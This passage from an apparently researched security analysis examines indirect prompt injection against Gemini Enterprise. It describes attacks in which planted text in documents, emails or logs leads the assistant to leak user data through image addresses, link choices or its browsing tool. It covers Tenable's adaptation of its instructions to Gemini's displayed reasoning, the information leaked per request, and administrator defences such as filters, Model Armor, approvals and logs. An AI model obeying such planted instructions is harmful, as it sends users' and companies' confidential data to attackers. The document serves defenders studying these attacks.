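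The attacker can respond by supplying complete addresses in advance and having the model choose among them, so that each choice reveals some information. In a July 2026 entry, Willison (2026) describes such an attack on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. The tool could follow links it found on a page, so the attacker's site offered an alphabetical directory with a separate link for each letter. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing links. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links found on the pages it fetches.

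The amount that leaks this way is easy to work out. Choosing one address from a set of *N* reveals log₂ *N* bits of information. If a secret has *L* characters, each drawn at random from *A* possible ones, the number of requests needed is

*L* × log₂ *A* / log₂ *N*

An API key of 40 characters, each drawn from 64 possibilities, holds 40 × 6 = 240 bits. With 64 prepared addresses, an attacker learns 6 bits per request and needs 40 requests. With 1,024 addresses, each request reveals 10 bits and 24 requests are enough. A 1,000-word email of 6,000 characters would take about 6,000 requests at one character each, whereas GeminiJack could send it in about one request.

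Embrace The Red says an attacker might use thousands of addresses, but that requests may arrive out of order and a browser may not load the same address twice. Link grounding therefore makes it impractical to steal long documents. It offers less protection for a password or a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a merger is going ahead. Stealing a yes-or-no fact takes a single request.

### When nothing needs to be rendered

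The controls on images and links govern what the employee's browser does with an answer. An assistant that can open web pages by itself can contact an attacker without that browser. Tenable used this method in the Gemini Trifecta, a set of three flaws it published in September 2025.

Tenable's researchers found that Gemini filtered images, sent links through a Google address and cut off some suspicious answers. They turned to Gemini's browsing tool, which fetches live web pages to summarise them. Gemini rejected their first attempt as suspicious. They then adapted their instructions to the steps Gemini displayed while working, and got it to request a page on their server with the user's saved information in the address. Nothing unusual had to appear in the answer. Tenable's advisory *Gemini Browsing Tool* notes that the image and Markdown defences did not apply and that Gemini did not require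 confirmation.

The stolen data was the user's saved information and location, so the damage was smaller than if a company's mail and files had been stolen. The Trifecta also showed that when an assistant displays its reasoning, as Gemini Enterprise now does, the display can help an attacker practise.

The other two flaws still relied on links. In one, planted text in a server log made Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant for administrators, show a phishing link. In the other, instructions inserted into a user's search history led Gemini to write a link containing personal data. Google stopped Cloud Assist from rendering links in its log summaries, withdrew the vulnerable model behind the search feature, and blocked the browsing tool from sending data out in this kind of attack.

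Lidzborski proposes a broader rule, which ordinary software would enforce instead of the model. Once an assistant has read Workspace data, it may not fetch anything from outside for the rest of the session. If Google counted loading an image as a fetch, this rule would have stopped GeminiJack, because the assistant always read company data before writing its answer. It would also have stopped the browsing tool from leaking a company's mail. However, an employee could not ask the assistant to read an internal budget and then fetch a competitor's published accounts for comparison.

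### Reports from 2026

No public report from 2026 appears to describe an image or link leak in Gemini Enterprise's own search assistant. That is mildly encouraging, though there might also be no public report if Google had quietly fixed a privately reported flaw.

SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reports a flaw in another Google product, a platform for building chatbots. Google patched it between April and June. The flaw let an attacker steal chat logs and login details, but the attacker already needed some permissions in the customer's project and used malicious code rather than planted text. The Antigravity leak is closer to GeminiJack. Google now includes Antigravity among the developer tools in Gemini Enterprise, so a company that bought the product for its search may also have programmers using a tool in which 0DIN found the old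 image problem.

### What a rendering fix is worth if the model still obeys

A complete block on outside images would have defeated the attack Noma demonstrated. If the attacker then has to fall back on a link, theft becomes much rarer. In the example of a company with 1,000 employees, the attacker could expect one theft every ten weeks. If only one employee in 20 clicks the link, another invented figure, the average wait becomes

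10 × 20 = 200 weeks

or nearly four years.

Even with a rendering fix, a poisoned document could still make the assistant misstate a budget or give the wrong bank details for a supplier, because neither requires any data to leave the organization.

The rendering fix also doesn't cover the assistant's newer abilities to send mail and share files. An attacker who can get the model to forward an email doesn't need an image to steal data. The assistant is supposed to ask the employee before each such action, but Lidzborski warned that people who check requests carefully at first eventually "become approval bots".

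In April 2026 Google wrote, in discussing its defences for Workspace, that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". A good rendering filter is still worth having because it takes little effort to add and removes the only route that needed nothing from the employee beyond an ordinary search. It may prevent most thefts of this kind if the assistant only answers questions. If the assistant can also browse, send mail and share files, each of those abilities needs its own limit.

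## What customers can restrict and monitor

A company's administrators can limit what the Gemini Enterprise assistant reads and does, and decide how much of its activity to log. They had many more settings for this in late 2026 than when Noma found the flaw, but most are optional. The company can't inspect Google's fix or change how the model treats the text it retrieves.

### Limiting what the search can read

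An administrator can restrict a Drive data store to certain folders or shared drives. Google Cloud's *Add filters to a Google Drive data store* describes an include filter, which makes only the listed locations searchable, and an exclude filter, which removes the listed locations from search. Either can interrupt the attack at two points, because the search won't return a poisoned document from a blocked location or collect confidential files from one.

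An include filter is safer than an exclude filter because new folders stay out of the search until somebody adds them. With an exclude filter, a new folder of merger papers is searchable from the day someone creates it. However, an include filter can leave answers incomplete. An employee who finds nothing may conclude that a file doesn't exist, when the administrator left its folder off the list.

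Drive filters may not cover everything the assistant can do. In June and July 2026, Google Cloud announced that filters for SharePoint, OneDrive and Jira Data Center would apply to the assistant's actions as well as its searches. Its release notes up to 22 October contain no such announcement for Drive, where the assistant's actions include finding and reading files. An administrator can check by putting a harmless file in a blocked folder and asking the assistant to open it.

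In July 2025, administrators could also exclude a Drive data store from generative AI features. That should have stopped GeminiJack for that source, since the search could have listed a poisoned Doc without giving it to the model. Employees would have received a list of files instead of a written answer. Google Cloud's set-up instructions from late 2026 do not include the option, so it seems to have been removed, at least for Drive. Few customers may have understood it. When someone asked about it in *Optional features when creating a data store with vertexAI*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply suggested reporting the lack of documentation. An administrator who wants a similar effect now has to leave the source out of the app, which also removes it from ordinary search.

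Since 28 September 2026, administrators have been able to grant access to individual data stores, as they already could for individual apps. These permissions control who can use a data store, while the older permission filter controls which of its documents each person sees. A company could use them to give a small finance team its own app for confidential files.

Separate apps help most if they keep text written by outsiders away from confidential data. If one app searches mail and another searches contracts, a poisoned email retrieved in the first can't make the assistant search the contracts. An attacker could still use it to steal other emails. Separation also makes search considerably less useful, since employees have to know which app to ask and can no longer get one answer from all the company's data.

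Google Workspace's *Manage Gemini Enterprise agents for Workspace users* describes access policies that Workspace administrators can set for the product's editions and for individual agents. Cutting off all access to Workspace data would be a reasonable emergency measure during a suspected attack, though employees would lose much of what they can search.

### Hiding sensitive data from the model

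Sensitive Data Protection is a Google Cloud service that recognises types of data such as credit card numbers. Since 31 August 2026, administrators have been able to attach its policies to Gemini Enterprise's connectors and apps. Google Cloud's Drive instructions describe a policy that inspects and de-identifies retrieved data, while the release notes describe policies that block it. Whether data is de-identified or blocked may depend on how the administrator writes the policy.

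The wording about retrieved data suggests that the check happens before the model reads the text. If so, the planted instructions would still reach the model, but some of the data the attacker wanted would not.

This works best for data with a recognisable format, such as card numbers and many API keys. A standard detector would probably miss a plan to buy a competitor, because the plan is ordinary prose. The policy also affects people who need the data for their work. A payroll clerk who asks for an employee's bank details may get an answer without them, so a company might want a looser policy in an app that only the payroll team can use.

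### What Model Armor examines

Model Armor is Google Cloud's service for screening the inputs and outputs of AI applications. It is available in every edition of Gemini Enterprise at no extra cost.

Google's documents give different impressions of whether Model Armor is on by default. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026) announced in September 2025 that the integration improved security "by default". However, Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* says an administrator has to create templates (sets of screening rules), then switch the service on and enter the templates' names. A company that has done none of this should assume Model Armor is off.

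A template has two modes. "Inspect and block", the default for templates created in the console, stops a request or answer that breaks the rules and shows the employee an error. "Inspect only" lets everything through, so a company can see how often a filter would interfere before turning on blocking. If 1,000 employees each ask ten questions a day and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the answers, blocking would withhold 100 good answers a day. The administrator also chooses whether the assistant stops working or continues without screening when Model Armor is unavailable.

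Going by Google's documentation, Model Armor does not examine retrieved documents. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise* says that Gemini Enterprise sends users' inputs and the assistant's outputs for screening, and that files are screened only when someone uploads them to the assistant. Model Armor could therefore check a poisoned document that an employee uploaded, but the same document would go to the model without that check if the search retrieved it from Drive.

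This makes Model Armor much less useful against GeminiJack than its description suggests. Google recommends using the prompt injection filter on users' prompts, but in this attack the user's prompt is a harmless question about budgets. Google may screen retrieved text in some other way, but customers can't configure or test that with Model Armor.

Screening the answers is more promising, because the model put the stolen data in an image address in its answer. A sensitive data filter might detect a card number in that address, and a filter for malicious addresses might detect the attacker's server. Neither would be likely to catch a business plan being sent to a newly registered domain. The screening would also have to finish before the browser received the image address.

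Google advises against using the prompt injection filter on answers because it can add delay and false alarms. The Model Armor integration does not screen custom agents that a company has built with outside tools and connected to Gemini Enterprise.

No one seems to have independently measured Model Armor's detection rate in Gemini Enterprise. Google has announced several improvements to the prompt injection filter, including a May 2026 version meant to produce far fewer false positives, but its release notes include no rates. Even a high detection rate for typed prompts would be little evidence that the filter stops an attack whose instructions arrive through search.

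VPC Service Controls, another Google Cloud control, would probably not have stopped GeminiJack. *Architecting Gemini Enterprise for Regulated Industries*, a post on Google's security forum, describes it as a perimeter around data resources that prevents exfiltration, but in GeminiJack the employee's browser sent the data out after it had legitimately received the answer.

### Actions that change files or send messages

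In Noma's attack, the assistant could only find data and leak it. The Drive connector can now also share, update, copy, create and trash files, according to Google Cloud. A list that Google Cloud last updated on 11 August 2026 had no share, update or trash action for Drive, so those three are probably recent.

Sharing is the most serious addition because it could replace the image request. If planted instructions made the assistant share a file with an outside account, the attacker would get the whole file, however long. Drive's own rules should still apply, so a company that forbids sharing with outsiders would probably be protected.

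An attacker could use the update action to change a supplier's bank details. They could also have the assistant copy the planted instructions into a document the company owns, where the instructions would remain after someone deleted the original email. An attacker could trash files to cause disruption, although employees can normally restore them for a while.

Google's instructions clearly describe approval for only some actions. Google Cloud's *Extend the assistant with actions* explains that an employee must first authorise a connected service, but this does not approve each later action. For a new email or calendar event, the assistant prepares a draft and the employee clicks Send.

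| Action | Approval in Google's instructions |
|---|---|
| Send a new email from the chat | Employee can edit the draft, then clicks Send |
| Create a calendar event from the chat | Employee can edit the draft, then clicks Send |
| Share, update or trash a Drive file | Authorisation of the service, with no separate step for each action |
| Forward an email or create a mail filter | Authorisation of the service, with no separate step for each action |
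| Action by a scheduled agent that involves other people | Agent pauses until the user approves |
| Sending or writing step in an automated workflow | No approval step |

The product may require confirmation for Drive actions even though the instructions don't mention it. In August 2025, Google Cloud wrote that the assistant performs an action "with confirmation from the user", a general statement that may also apply to Drive. The AI Agent Index lists no approval requirements for the product, but the Send button is one. Administrators should test each Drive action on a harmless file before letting employees use it.

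The workflow entry comes from Google Cloud's *Use connector actions*, which explains how employees can add actions, such as sending an email, to a series of automated steps. An earlier step can supply the email's recipient or text. If that step reads outside mail, planted text might influence what the workflow sends and to whom. The rule about scheduled agents dates from December 2025, and Google has since expanded the workflow tool, so the rule may not cover every workflow.

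Approval works well when the assistant proposes something the employee never asked for. Someone who only wanted budget figures would be surprised to see a draft email to a stranger. Approval works less well when the employee asked for an email and the assistant added a paragraph or a hidden recipient, because people often send a draft without reading every field.

Administrators can avoid much of this risk by disabling individual actions for a data store, as Google Cloud's *Manage actions* describes. Employees lose little if sharing, updating and trashing are turned off in a search tool, because they can still do these things in Drive. However, disabling actions may not reduce the connector's access. For the Microsoft 365 connector, Google wrote in notes copied by Releasebot that the product requests only the permissions the enabled actions need. The Drive documentation contains no such statement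 and lists write access among the permissions users grant.

Canvas, the product's tool for creating documents, is also worth checking. Since November 2026 it has been able to build and preview interactive web pages. A page written by the model could include an externally hosted image, and Google did not state in its announcement whether the preview blocks such images. Companies that don't need Canvas can leave it off.

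### Whether the logs would reveal an attack

Since 4 February 2026, administrators have had access to logs of employees' queries and the assistant's answers. They can also use traces, which record the steps behind an answer. Google Cloud introduced traces in preview in March and made them generally available in June. Since August, traces have been able to follow a request from the employee's prompt, through the tools the assistant used, to the connected source.

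A company with full logging on could probably reconstruct most of an attack like GeminiJack. The query log would contain the employee's question about budgets. If the assistant then searched for salary letters, the trace should show a tool call that the employee hadn't asked for. The logged answer might contain the image address with the stolen text in it, if Google logs the model's original output rather than a cleaned-up version.

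The company would need other records for a full investigation. It could check network logs to see whether the browser requested the image, and Gmail or Drive records to help identify who sent or shared the poisoned item.

The traces' more detailed records include prompts and answers only if the administrator allows content logging before an attack. Without it, an investigator might see that the assistant called Gmail twice but not what it searched for. The new logs can't show whether anyone used GeminiJack before Google fixed it, because they did not exist in 2025.

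Model Armor's audit logs record whether it flagged a prompt or an answer, but not the text. The logs therefore help customers spot a problem, but are much less useful for working out what an attacker took.

Full logs create their own risk because they put copies of employees' questions and the company's confidential answers in one place. Google advises against logging this text through Model Armor's templates, since anyone with a certain log-viewing role could read it. It suggests sending the logs to storage with stricter access instead.

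Someone also has to review the logs. Google provides counts of requests to each connector, but one theft might add only a few requests to thousands of ordinary ones. A better alert would flag any answer containing an image from an outside server. Such answers should be rare in a company search tool, so the alert would probably produce few false alarms.

### Limiting Drive to three shared drives

Suppose a company of 1,000 employees restricts its Drive data store to three shared drives, for finance, projects and company policies. It leaves its separate Gmail and Calendar data stores connected to the same app. It does not turn on the setting that includes Drive documents from other organisations.

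| Poisoned item | Can the search still retrieve it? |
|---|---|
| Doc that an outsider shares with an employee | Probably not |
| Email from an outsider | Yes, in the recipient's searches |
| Calendar invite from an outsider | Yes, if it reaches the employee's calendar |
| File that a contractor adds to one of the three drives | Yes, for anyone who can open it |
| Outside text that an employee pastes into a file in those drives | Yes, for anyone who can open the file |

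The first answer is only "probably not" because Google Cloud's description of the filter is unclear. Google Cloud says the search covers only the listed shared drives, but the only exclusion it specifies is content in other shared drives. It doesn't mention files in employees' personal drives or files that others have shared with them. The company should test whether the filter excludes both.

If an attack succeeds, the assistant can still reach the searching employee's mailbox and calendar, and any files in the three drives that the employee can open. The company has blocked the search from its other shared drives, and probably from its personal drives too. But the search can still find information that people have copied from those drives into emails, such as a salary figure in a message from HR.

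The filter also does little to prevent attacks by email. If an attacker emails all 1,000 employees, each employee's searches can retrieve their own copy, so a retrieval is as likely as with a Doc that the whole company can open (99.3% a week in the earlier invented example). Sending 1,000 emails is more conspicuous, and a spam filter may stop many of them, but with the same figures, even 50 copies would almost certainly lead to a retrieval within a year.

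The company could close the email and calendar routes by moving Gmail and Calendar to a second app with no access to Drive. A stranger could then no longer use an email to reach the finance drive through the search, but could still use one to steal the recipient's mail and calendar entries. Malicious instructions would normally get into the Drive app only through someone who can add files to one of the three drives, or an employee who copies in outside text. However, employees could no longer get one answer about a project that draws on both its files and the emails about it.
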